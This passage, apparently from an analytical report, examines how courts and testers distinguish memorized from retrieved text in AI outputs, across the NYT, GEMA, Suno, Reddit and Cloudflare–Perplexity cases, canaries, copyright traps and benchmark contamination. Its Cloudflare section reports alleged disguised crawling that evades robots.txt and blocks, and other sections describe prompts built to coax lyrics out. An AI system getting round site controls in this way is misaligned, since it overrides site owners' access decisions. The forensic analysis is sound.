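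The parties' first expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert found that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them, which OpenAI uses to rebut a claim that it had hidden where the text came from. The reason the source was obvious may also indicate whether the model remembered the text or read it. If the answer linked to the article, the text probably came from Browse, and if the user had pasted the article in, it probably came from the prompt. Memory would be the better explanation if the user had only named an article and asked for its opening. A breakdown of the 63 by reason would help distinguish remembered text from text the model read.

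The conversations would make it easier to distinguish remembered text from retrieved text. OpenAI had two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which together with the sample make 108 million. The News Plaintiffs say that neither older collection contains any conversations with retrieval. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed its regurgitation filter.

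The older collections come close to a closed-book test of ordinary use. Neither Browse nor the filter affects them, so an investigator would need only to discard the conversations in which the user had supplied the passage. The rest would be good evidence of recall. OpenAI's brief gives only the combined figure of 68. Even if all 68 were in the older collections, that would be less than one per million conversations.

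### Tests with chosen articles

Both sides also ran experiments, which avoid some of these problems because the tester controls the prompt. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and collected over 68,000 outputs, none of which contained a verbatim passage.

Finding no hits favors OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the prompts would fail on all of the publishers' works. The publishers claim 10.8 million works. When a random sample of 710 produces no hits, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the hit rate is about 3 / 710, or 0.42%. The result is therefore compatible with the same prompts working on up to about 45,000 of the works. Freeman and colleagues' results suggest that the memorized articles are a small and unusual group, which a random sample is likely to miss.

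In another test, the expert took one article from each of 19 outlets and sent ChatGPT over 9,400 adversarial prompts. It reproduced an average of 2.3% of the articles' content. That average can hide large differences between articles, since it would be the same if ChatGPT had reproduced 44% of one article and none of the other eighteen.

The publishers' experts went much further. According to OpenAI, those for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent over 250 million prompts. They used models that OpenAI had never released and settings available only through the API. They obtained part of the text for fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those. OpenAI calls these attempts extreme, and for a claim about ordinary readers that is fair. As tests of what is in the weights, they are the most useful experiments in the case, because API tests of unreleased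 models are less likely to involve a search tool than conversations in the ChatGPT app. (OpenAI doesn't describe the search settings in its summary of either side's experiments.)

A small percentage can also represent many articles. The Times alone claims 6,030,928 articles, so if 2.6% of them could be partly extracted, that would be about 157,000. But 4.4% of an 800-word article is only 35 words, and the prompts sometimes contained article text. For passages this short, a scorer has to subtract anything the prompt supplied, as with the song and its chorus.

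The publishers have since searched OpenAI's training data, which is a more direct way to show what the company trained on. OpenAI let their experts do this on its laptops in a closely controlled room in San Francisco. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts say that it used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in training.

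This evidence doesn't depend on any output, so Browse can't have affected it. It also doesn't show memorization, since Llama trained on many books that it could not reproduce. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that language models are "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". That remark doesn't show memorization either, because news stories follow conventions, and a model can predict them well without having stored any particular one.

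### What the logs could show

A complete tool log would settle, for most matches, whether ChatGPT remembered the words or read them. For each match, it would contain the query, the snippets, the page requests and the excerpt that ChatGPT read. If the matching words were in the excerpt, ChatGPT could have copied them. If the log showed no search, and the user hadn't supplied the passage, the words came from the weights.

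The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed or damaged much of this evidence. In their sanctions motion of July 2026, they accuse it of deleting billions of conversations and nearly all its API logs, and of compressing tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. (The parties agreed to end the continuing part of that duty in October 2025, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).)

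They also say that the 20 million sample contains too few conversations with retrieval. OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. (The motion elsewhere puts the total at over two million, but these figures add up to about 1.7 million.)

The replacements could not credibly have hidden a common problem without some reason for verbatim copies to be concentrated in the 1.7 million missing conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a verbatim copy, the sample should have had 2,000 of them. Nearly all of these would have had to be in the missing conversations, at a rate of about one in 880, compared with one in 833,000 in the rest of the sample. But the replacements could easily have distorted a smaller count, such as how many of the 24 involved Browse, which the publishers need for their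 claims about retrieval.

OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a cleaner version in January 2026, a week before the parties had to finish gathering evidence. The publishers say that many redactions remain, including some of their own names and web domains. An investigator would need the domain name in a page request log to establish that ChatGPT had visited the newspaper's site. OpenAI also told the publishers that it has no documentation covering all the fields in its logs, so an investigator might not know what an entry records.

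The Times could check its own server logs for requests from ChatGPT. OpenAI's browsing software identifies itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User", and OpenAI publishes the software's internet addresses. If ChatGPT-User requested an article seconds before ChatGPT quoted it, Browse is the likely source.

The absence of a request from the newspaper's server records is harder to interpret. Bing supplies the snippets, so a search that stops at them sends no request to the newspaper's server. By OpenAI's figure, such searches account for over 96% of the disputed copies. ChatGPT may also find the article on another site. The publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of Bing's index, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), an item on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. If that is true and ChatGPT read articles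 from the copy, the newspaper would have no record of it either.

The Times began refusing all requests from ChatGPT-User in April 2024, which provides a rough check on where later quotations came from. If ChatGPT then quoted a Times article that was too new for the training data, the words can't have come from the model's weights. Assuming the block worked, they probably came from a snippet, another website or the user.

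### Copilot and the claims before the judge

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that Microsoft makes similar claims about Copilot. A low count of verbatim answers from Copilot would be even weaker evidence about memorization than one from ChatGPT, because the Times's complaint about Microsoft's Bing products is largely that they collect text from the web while answering. A match would be evidence of recall only if a record showed that Bing had not supplied the passage. A low count would help Microsoft more against the claim that Copilot republishes articles, since it hardly matters for that claim whether the text came from the model's memory or the web.

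On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PPC Land reports that the publishers seek judgment on retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft, because they want the court to decide first whether to punish OpenAI over the missing logs. Their motion against OpenAI is about training. Yet in its answer of 23 October, OpenAI again cites the 24 cases and accuses the publishers of mixing up pretraining and browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The accusation may be fair, but the count of 24 cases doesn't separate the two either.

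The publishers replied to the companies' motions on the same day. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that copying for training and copying for retrieval both serve the original purpose of bringing news to readers. If the judge agrees, whether the model remembered an article or retrieved it would matter less for liability, though he would still need to know this to decide which copies belong to which claim. A court in Munich had already ruled on song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, but on 2 November the parties in New York were still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

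## GEMA against OpenAI: song lyrics in the Munich court

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies on 13 November 2024, according to MediaLaws' *Gema v. OpenAI*. The case (42 O 14139/24) concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. Both sides agreed on what the models had trained on, whereas the publishers in New York have had to search OpenAI's training data and argue over its logs. Nobody in the Munich case claimed that ChatGPT had searched the web. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour.

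### Short questions with web search off

According to LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers tested ChatGPT by asking for a song's lyrics by title, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. Apart from the title, the questions contained none of the lyrics. The lawyers used GPT-4 and custom agents based on GPT-4o, which are versions of the chatbot that a user configures.

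The judgment states that no web search took place and that the lawyers had switched off the search function in the custom agents. It mentions no such setting for GPT-4. But German judges state agreed facts plainly and attribute disputed ones to a party, and this judgment states the absence of a search plainly. In the court's summary of its defence, OpenAI doesn't argue that ChatGPT had looked the lyrics up.

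OpenAI's silence on this point is useful evidence, because the company ran the servers and a record of a search would have undermined GEMA's claim that the models contained the songs.

The lawyers' instructions for the custom agents also said that the chatbot was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. OpenAI objected that this instruction, together with repeated attempts, had provoked the answers. The instruction may have made ChatGPT more likely to recite lyrics, but it contained none, so it can't have been their source.

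### How much of each song matched

ChatGPT reproduced such large parts of five songs that the court had no doubt the originals were recognizable. For the other four, the court relied on a verse or chorus that matched word for word, with invented text around it. Because the lawyers had typed the titles, title words in those passages are not evidence of recall:

| Song | Matching words | Words from the title | New words |
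|---|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| "36 Grad" | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| "Es schneit" | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| "Über den Wolken" | 74 | 3 | 71 |

The court gives the totals for the first two songs. The other figures come from counting the passages printed in the judgment. ChatGPT output the chorus of "Es schneit" three times, but only the first counts, since the model could have copied the other two from its own answer.

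Most of these passages are too short for the usual 50-token extraction test, but they are still too long to have matched by chance. Even if each token had a generous one-in-two chance of matching, the 11 new words in "Männer" (about 22 tokens) would all match only about once in four million attempts. That is far too rare for repeated prompts to explain the match.

ChatGPT gave the correct chorus of "36 Grad", then made up the first verse when the lawyers asked for it. A typical lyrics page has both, so a chatbot that had just read one would probably not have invented the verse. OpenAI cited such errors as evidence that most of the answers were hallucinations and not regurgitation. The errors also suggest that ChatGPT was drawing on memory rather than retrieval, although a search snippet containing only the chorus could have led to the same mistake.

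### From simple prompts to memorization

The court's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Research has established that models can memorize training texts and output them.
2. The nine lyrics were in the training data, which OpenAI did not dispute.
3. Very simple prompts led to answers in which the lyrics were clearly recognizable.
4. The lyrics are too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.
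5. The models had therefore memorized them.

Step 4 rules out chance, and the simple prompts in step 3 rule out the user as the source of the words. Only the agreed fact that no search took place rules out retrieval, which none of the steps do, and the court doesn't return to that fact in this part of its reasoning.

This omission could mislead anyone who applies the ruling to another case. According to the editors' headnote, a court can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. That comparison would be weak evidence if web search were on, because a chatbot is likely to search when asked for the lyrics of a named song.

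OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer, to show that users can provoke an output. One task is to multiply six by six, and another is to give the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the answers form lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". A user who enters the riddle in effect dictates the lyrics one word at a time, so the prompt determines the output. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose questions were nothing like it.

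The simplicity of the prompts also affected liability. The court held that an operator may no longer be responsible for an output that the user provokes, but that OpenAI was still responsible here.

The court went further than its evidence when it found that the models had taken over the lyrics completely. For "Männer" it identified only 15 matching words. GEMA explained the gaps by claiming that the models held the full texts and that random sampling had introduced the errors. That may be true, but the answers alone show only that the models had memorized parts of some songs.

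### Token probabilities

The judgment also discusses how confident a model is in each token. Programmers can request token probabilities through OpenAI's API, and GEMA claimed that for memorized text they are often close to 100%. The court mentions two measures that researchers use to detect memorization when they don't know the training data. Perplexity can be calculated for a passage of n tokens as

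perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. If every token had a probability of 98%, the perplexity would be 1.02, and at 20% it would be 5. The other measure, entropy, describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Both are low when the model is nearly certain what comes next.

The court reports no such measurements for the nine songs and didn't need them, because OpenAI had not disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The court treated a comparison of lyrics and outputs as sufficient.

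Low perplexity is evidence that a match is not due to chance, but it could not have ruled out retrieval. If ChatGPT had copied the lyrics from a fetched page, its induction heads would also have made each next word nearly certain.

Token probabilities would have been more useful for testing GEMA's explanation of the errors. Even if each of 50 tokens had a probability of 99%, random sampling would change at least one of them about 40% of the time, and one wrong word can lead the model away from the rest of a verse. But if the correct words of the missing verses had low probabilities even after the correct preceding lines, the better explanation would be that the model had not memorized those verses.

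### Learned patterns or stored copies

OpenAI argued that its models don't store or copy particular texts. It said the weights reflect relationships and patterns learned from all the training data, and the probability of a given series of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. It also said that nobody could point to a set of data inside the model that embodied one of the songs.

OpenAI accepted that the training texts had helped to shape the weights, but denied that the result was a copy in the legal sense. This argument is about what the weights contain, not whether the lyrics came from somewhere else.

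The court did not decide exactly how memorization works. It considered the difference between storing a text and having weights that reflect learned patterns irrelevant, as long as the model can generate tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a recording even though compression discards part of the sound. It also saw no need to locate a song in one place in the model, because some image files scatter their information too.

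A model can consist entirely of learned statistical relationships and still reproduce a chorus from them, so OpenAI's description of the technology and the court's conclusion can both be right. Whether that makes the model a copy of the lyrics is a question of copyright law, and more experiments with prompts would not settle it.

### What GEMA had to prove

In a German civil case, the parties supply the facts, and a claimant doesn't have to prove what the other side accepts. Both sides accepted facts that ruled out a web search, which GEMA's screenshots alone could not have done. GEMA therefore didn't need a tool log or access to the training data.

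GEMA also argued that the outputs were prima facie evidence (*Anscheinsbeweis*) that the model contained the lyrics. Under this rule, a court can infer a cause from the typical course of events unless the other side shows a serious possibility of a different one. GEMA said that when a developer feeds lyrics into a system and the system later outputs them, the system has typically stored them. OpenAI replied that experience does not support this generalization. It also denied having a duty to explain more about the inner workings of its systems, since it had already described how the models work.

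Without relying on either shortcut, the court was convinced of the memorization under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets judges weigh the evidence freely. Judges must be certain enough for practical purposes, but they need not rule out every conceivable doubt.

If OpenAI had claimed that ChatGPT searched the web, GEMA would have had to answer that claim, and the dispute might have turned to OpenAI's logs, as it did in New York. The Munich judgment is strong authority on the legal consequences when the parties agree that there was no search, but it offers little guidance on how to prove that there was none.

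### Suno and the missing melody

On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose software generates songs (case 42 O 763/25). The case concerned six pieces of music, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The recordings were in Suno's training data.

This time GEMA's staff and lawyers used longer prompts, with the full original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Schlager", but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Only the music in the resulting recordings can therefore be evidence of memory, because the model could have copied the lyrics from the prompt, just as it can copy a repeated chorus in a prefix test.

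GEMA again argued that comparing the outputs with the training data revealed memorization and that a chance match was practically impossible. Suno replied that the prompts had caused any similarity, because syllable count, stresses and punctuation dictate the rhythm and melodic contour. According to GEMA, the lyrics determine only which syllables to stress. The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the works by storing them in its model's parameters in Germany, so it evidently accepted that the model contained them.

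Suno has a point about rhythm, but many different tunes fit the same words. A tester could check the objection by entering the lyrics of a song that Suno had never trained on. If the software produced a melody close to the real one, the words would be enough to explain the similarity.

The number of attempts also matters, because GEMA chose the most striking example for each song. Its side entered 338 prompts, including 176 for "Atemlos" and only four for "Mambo No. 5", and each prompt produces two recordings. If 1% of recordings resembled the original by accident, the probability of at least one such resemblance would be about 97% for the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" and 8% for the eight recordings of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said that its other prompts had also led to infringing results. If most of them did, selection isn't a serious problem. A count of the matches for each song would show whether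 they did.

Suno also argued that its model is too small to hold even 1% of the training data, and asked why it should have stored these six songs in particular. If the size claim is correct, the model can't have memorized most of its training music, but it could still have memorized a small part. Repetition would likely explain why it stored these six, since hits like these probably occur many times in a collection taken from YouTube.

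### The appeals

The OpenAI case has gone to the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e), and the online case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending there. A German appeal court normally accepts the lower court's findings of fact unless it has specific reasons to doubt them. The appeal is therefore more likely to change the ruling on whether memorized lyrics count as a copy than the finding that no web search took place.

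The published Suno judgment names no appeal court, which doesn't rule out an appeal. GEMA can provisionally enforce the main orders in both cases if it first provides security of up to €200,000 per order against OpenAI and €150,000 against Suno.

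## Planted pages and retrieval switched off

In Munich, both sides accepted that ChatGPT had not searched the web. When parties disagree about this, a tester can use a text that could have reached the model by only one route. A page written today can't be in the weights of a model released last year, so a chatbot that reproduces it must have read it. If a text exists only in the training data and a model reproduces it in a closed-book test, the model must have memorized it.

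Anyone with a website can put up a new page, but planting a text only in the training data is much harder, because search tools can usually reach any online text that a training crawler can. Outsiders have therefore mostly used planted pages to prove retrieval, while the best tests for memorization come from researchers who train their own models.

### What a planted page needs

Suppose the newspaper from the earlier example publishes a web page that gives the Alder Street bridge's rivet count as 48,291,706, a number picked at random. A tester asks a chatbot how many rivets the bridge has and gets that number. The chance of guessing it is one in 100 million, and the newspaper picked it after the model was trained, so it must have come from the context.

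The page needs the random number because a model could guess that the bridge was closed for repairs. The tester also has to keep the number out of the question and earlier turns, and has to know that the provider hasn't switched to a newer model trained on the page. Testing within hours of publication rules out such a model, since training and releasing one takes far longer.

A failed test is weak evidence, because the search tool may not have found the page. A successful test shows that the product can retrieve that page, but not that it retrieved a ten-year-old article it reproduced on another occasion.

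### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Some customers of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had complained about Perplexity, an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes answers with links to its sources. The customers said they had blocked Perplexity's crawlers but it could still access their content.

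Cloudflare bought several new domain names and put content on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and Cloudflare had not made them publicly discoverable. In each site's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, Cloudflare asked them not to access any part of the site. It also used firewall rules to block the two crawlers that Perplexity declares, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

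When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity gave detailed information about what was on them. Cloudflare doesn't claim that the answers were verbatim, so they are evidence that Perplexity had read the pages, not that it copied them word for word. Details are enough evidence of reading if nobody could have guessed them from the domain name or the question.

Cloudflare could also watch its own servers. After it blocked the declared crawler, a visitor arrived that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare managed to block this visitor too, Perplexity fell back on other sources, and its answers became vaguer and lacked details from the original. That comparison is better evidence than the detailed answers alone, because a block on a website can't remove anything from a model's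 weights. (Cloudflare gives no count of questions or answers, though.)

Automated scanners often visit new domains, so an unfamiliar visitor is not suspicious in itself. Cloudflare therefore ran the same test with ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no follow-up visits from other crawlers. If the Chrome visitor had been a scanner that visits every new domain, it should have appeared in this test too.

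Perplexity disputed the attribution, saying that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside cloud browser service, for Perplexity's, according to PC Gamer. Cloudflare had counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day across the web, while Perplexity said it accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's daily requests. On those figures, at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic was Perplexity's.

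That may explain the millions of requests, but it is a poor explanation for the test sites, which hardly anybody knew existed. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) objected that the reply did not address the false browser identity. This is slightly unfair, since a cloud browser might identify itself as Chrome. Even if BrowserBase fetched the test pages so that Perplexity could answer the question, the text still reached the model through its context. The two companies disagree about who requested the pages, which matters to website owners but does not affect whether the text came from the model's weights or its context.

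Perplexity also said at the time that its assistant fetches pages on demand and does not store or index content ahead of time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*. But in a March 2026 court brief, Perplexity (2026) describes its answer engine as indexing public web content. The earlier statement may have covered only visits triggered by a user's question. A tester could help distinguish fetching on demand from storing content ahead of time by leaving a planted page up for a day, deleting it, and then asking about it for the first time. If the answer still contains the page's random number, somebody stored a copy.

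### Reddit's test post

Reddit wanted to know where Perplexity was getting Reddit posts. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity in New York, along with SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it accuses of scraping, or automatically collecting, Google's search results. Reddit says these companies take its posts from Google's results pages because it blocks scrapers from its own site.

Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a test post that only Google's search crawler could read, and compares it to a marked banknote. Within hours, Perplexity was answering queries with the post's contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or the scraping companies must have taken them from Google's results pages.

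The test supports two conclusions, but not equally well. The first is that the text came from retrieval, because a post only a few hours old is too new to have been used in training. Perplexity doesn't dispute this. It describes its product as a combination of language models and live search, and it told Reddit in 2024 that it wasn't training any models on Reddit content. Its head of legal, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation*, blames the lawsuits against the company on a "technological misunderstanding" of how its search engine differs from model training.

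A company can truthfully say that it trains no models and still deliver memorized text. According to Reddit, Perplexity's answer engine runs on another company's model, and that company may have trained on Reddit. Memorization could therefore explain verbatim text from a famous 2015 thread, but not from a post a few hours old.

The other conclusion, that the post came through Google's results pages, depends on the claim that only Google could read it. Reddit doesn't explain in the complaint how it kept everyone else out, and it doesn't reproduce the post or the queries. A scraper that pretended to be Google's crawler could have fetched the post directly from Reddit, unless Reddit also checked the visitor's IP address. Reddit's server log would show who had requested the page.

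The length of the match could also help identify the source. A results page normally displays only a snippet of each post. Suppose the test post had 200 words, with a random code word near the beginning and another near the end, and Google displayed only the first. If Perplexity's answer contained both, the results page can't have been the only source. If it contained just the first, Reddit's explanation would be much more plausible. Reddit says that "the contents" came back, which could mean all of the post or only part of it.

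In its brief, Perplexity calls the returned text "similar" to the test post and objects that Reddit can't say which defendant did the scraping. Its main argument is that even if the text did come from scraped results, using material after someone else has got past a technical barrier doesn't legally count as circumventing the barrier. It offers no other explanation of how the post reached its answer engine. That silence is weaker evidence than OpenAI's in Munich, because Perplexity was asking the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone, and a defendant doesn't need to give its own version of the facts at that stage.

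According to records Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena, the three scraping companies made about 3.1 billion automated visits to results pages with Reddit content between 1 and 13 July 2025. (Elsewhere in the complaint, Reddit puts the total at "almost three billion".) SerpApi also listed Perplexity as a customer on its website. This evidence makes the route through Google plausible, but it doesn't show that the test post took that route.

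Judge Paul Engelmayer has let the main claims go ahead, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. He found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented Google's protection, in part because Reddit alleges that Perplexity ran the queries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The ruling doesn't confirm that the test worked, because a judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true. SerpApi's records would leave little doubt if they contain a query from Perplexity, sent before its answer, that returned the test post.

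### Paywalled pages and encyclopedia entries

Publishers have also sued Perplexity over texts they had not planted. CNN sued on 28 May 2026 over more than 17,000 works, according to PPC Land. One of its examples is the paywalled article that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser reproduced.

A paywall is a weaker control than a new page. Even if the user had not paid, the article might be old enough to be in the model's training data, or another site might have copied it. If CNN published the article after the model's training cut-off, and the passage quotes nothing older, the words must have come from the context. A browser assistant might have read them in the page's code, because some paywalls only cover the text on the screen, or Perplexity's search index might hold a copy. CNN could tell which happened by publishing a new article with slightly different wording in the hidden code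 than in the version that search crawlers receive.

The source of a match is even harder to identify for encyclopedia entries. In its complaint of September 2025, Britannica (2025) says that Perplexity copies its content, feeds it to a retrieval system and often outputs it verbatim or nearly so. That may well be how it happens, but many of Britannica's entries have been online for years, and the models that Perplexity uses may have memorized some of them. A match with an old entry could therefore come from either retrieval or memory. A match with an entry that Britannica wrote last week would point to retrieval, because the models are unlikely to have been trained on it.

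### The same question with retrieval on and off

For an old text, the tester can keep the question the same and switch retrieval on and off, ideally many times because sampling is random. The results might look like this:

| Retrieval on | Retrieval off | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Not reproduced | The model probably copied a retrieved page |
| Reproduced | Reproduced | The weights are sufficient, but the model may still have copied when it had the page |
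| Not reproduced | Reproduced | The text is in the weights, and retrieval got in the way |
| Not reproduced | Not reproduced | No evidence for either route |

In the laboratory, Zeng and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the third row: unrelated documents suppressed recall of memorized emails.

A chatbot that fails to reproduce a text with retrieval off may still have memorized it. Suppose it reproduces an article in 18 of 20 attempts with search on and in none of 20 with search off. The gap is far too large for chance, so retrieval made the difference for this question. But a model that recalled the article 10% of the time without search would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. A longer prefix might also bring out text that a question with only the title does not.

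Turning off web search may not disconnect the company's document store, saved memory or uploaded files. An instruction such as "do not search" leaves the search tool available, so the model may still use it. An API request with no tools is a better test.

Advance Local Media and other news publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in New York in February 2025. They allege that its Command models reproduce their articles and invent others under their names. Comparing outputs with retrieval on and off could help explain both. An invented article suggests that the model had neither read nor memorized the real one. If the same request returned the real article with retrieval on and an invented one with retrieval off, that would be good evidence that the real article came from retrieval. The evidence would be much weaker if the requests were for different articles, because one might be famous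 and the other obscure.

In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claims that Cohere had challenged. As in Reddit's case, the question was whether the allegations were sufficient if true, so she did not have to determine which words came from the model's weights.

### Canaries and exposure

Researchers can test for memorization by planting a text in the training data. Carlini and colleagues called such a text a canary in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). A canary is a fixed phrase with a random part, for example "The Alder Street archive code is" followed by six random digits. After training, the developer checks whether the model assigns the planted digits a higher probability than other six-digit sequences.

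The measure of that preference is called exposure. Let R be the set of all possible random parts and r the one that the developer planted. The tester calculates how probable the model finds the phrase with each member of R and ranks them, with the most probable first. Then

exposure(r) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(r)

Six digits allow a million codes, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. The possible results include:

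| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of doing this well without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the random choice of digits. If the model never trained on the canary, the planted code is equally likely to have any rank, even if the model happens to like round numbers or repeated digits. Each extra point of exposure therefore halves the probability that the result is luck. (With larger sets, testers estimate the rank from a sample, because they can't try every candidate.)

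Exposure avoids the problem with the medical abbreviations, which a model could continue from general knowledge without having memorized the passage. A model might predict from general knowledge that six digits should come next, but not which six, so all the wrong codes act as controls for the right one.

It also detects memories too weak to extract. With a million codes, the average probability per code is at most one in a million. A planted code with a probability of one in 100,000 could therefore rank first, which gives the highest possible exposure, even though the model would almost never output it. Someone who only read the model's answers would miss it, so the method normally requires token probabilities.

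High exposure is evidence of memorization only if the canary is not in the context, because copying it from there would also push its exposure close to the maximum. The test therefore has to be closed-book as well.

### Copyright traps

A developer can plant canaries to measure how much a model memorizes. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work at all. Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps to catch competitors who copied them. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues adapted this idea by inserting made-up sequences into books and training a model with 1.3 billion weights on the result. They chose at random which sequences to insert, so the others could serve as controls.

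A model of this size memorizes little by itself, and the traps had to be repeated many times. Existing methods could not detect a medium-length sequence even after 100 repetitions. With 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, the test reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen inserted sequence higher than a randomly chosen control 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

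One such comparison proves very little, but an owner can use many traps. Suppose a publisher creates 100 pairs of sequences, tosses a coin for each pair and publishes only the winner. If the developer never used the texts, the published sequence should score higher in about 50 pairs, with a standard deviation of 5. At 75% per pair it should do so in about 75, which is five standard deviations more. (The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent.)

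Repetition makes the trap hard to use in practice. Readers would notice a meaningless sentence printed 1,000 times in a novel. A website owner can hide it in the page's code, but developers routinely remove repeated text before training, and a filter that removes the trap may leave the rest of the page in the data. So finding no signal doesn't show that the developer left the page out of training.

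A trap on a public web page has a second weakness, because a search tool can read it too. If a chatbot with web access outputs the trap, it may have retrieved the page during the conversation, so the output is evidence of training only if the tester has ruled out retrieval.

### Old and new versions of a page

Many disputes concern articles that went online years before anyone thought of planting a page. If the owner has since changed the text, an investigator can check which version the output matches.

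Suppose the newspaper corrects "eastern pier" in the bridge story to "western pier" after the model's training cut-off. If a chatbot reproduces the sentence with "western", it very probably read the corrected page, because the weights contain only the old version. The model could get a single word wrong by chance, so several arbitrary changes are better evidence. Spelling corrections don't count, since a model might make them by itself.

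An output with "eastern" is more ambiguous. It could come from the weights, an archive, an outdated search index or one of the three hundred websites that carried the original story and never corrected it. If one in five of the copies that a search tool might use is outdated, a model answering from memory is five times as likely to produce the old wording as one answering from retrieval (1 / 0.2). If nearly all of them are outdated, the old wording is hardly evidence of memory. Making more changes to the article doesn't help, because an outdated copy has the old wording throughout.

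In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues estimated how recent models' knowledge of each source was by measuring how well the models predicted successive versions of the same documents. The result often differed from the developer's stated cut-off, partly because new collections of web text contain many old copies. An investigator therefore can't assume that the weights hold the last version before the cut-off. This makes little difference to the bridge story, where every version before the correction contained "eastern", but it would matter for a Wikipedia article with hundreds of revisions.

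Comparing versions also assumes that a model copies the fetched page faithfully. A model that has memorized the old sentence may write "eastern" in a passage otherwise copied from the corrected page. The new words elsewhere in the passage would then show that it had read the page, and "eastern" might be the only visible sign that it had memorized the old sentence.

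## Benchmark answers: recalled, found online or leaked by the tester

A benchmark has to keep its problems and answers fixed so that developers can compare models over time, whereas a newspaper can correct an old article or plant a new page. A model that outputs a benchmark's reference answer word for word may have trained on that answer, or it may have found it on the web, in files that came with the problem, or in the tester's own questions. If the answer is short, a capable model may also have worked it out.

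SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, involves all of these possibilities. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report or request, along with the project's code from before human programmers addressed it, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reference answer, or "gold patch", is the change those programmers made. Since the projects are public, every gold patch was on the web before the benchmark existed.

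### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Models had also trained on the solutions.

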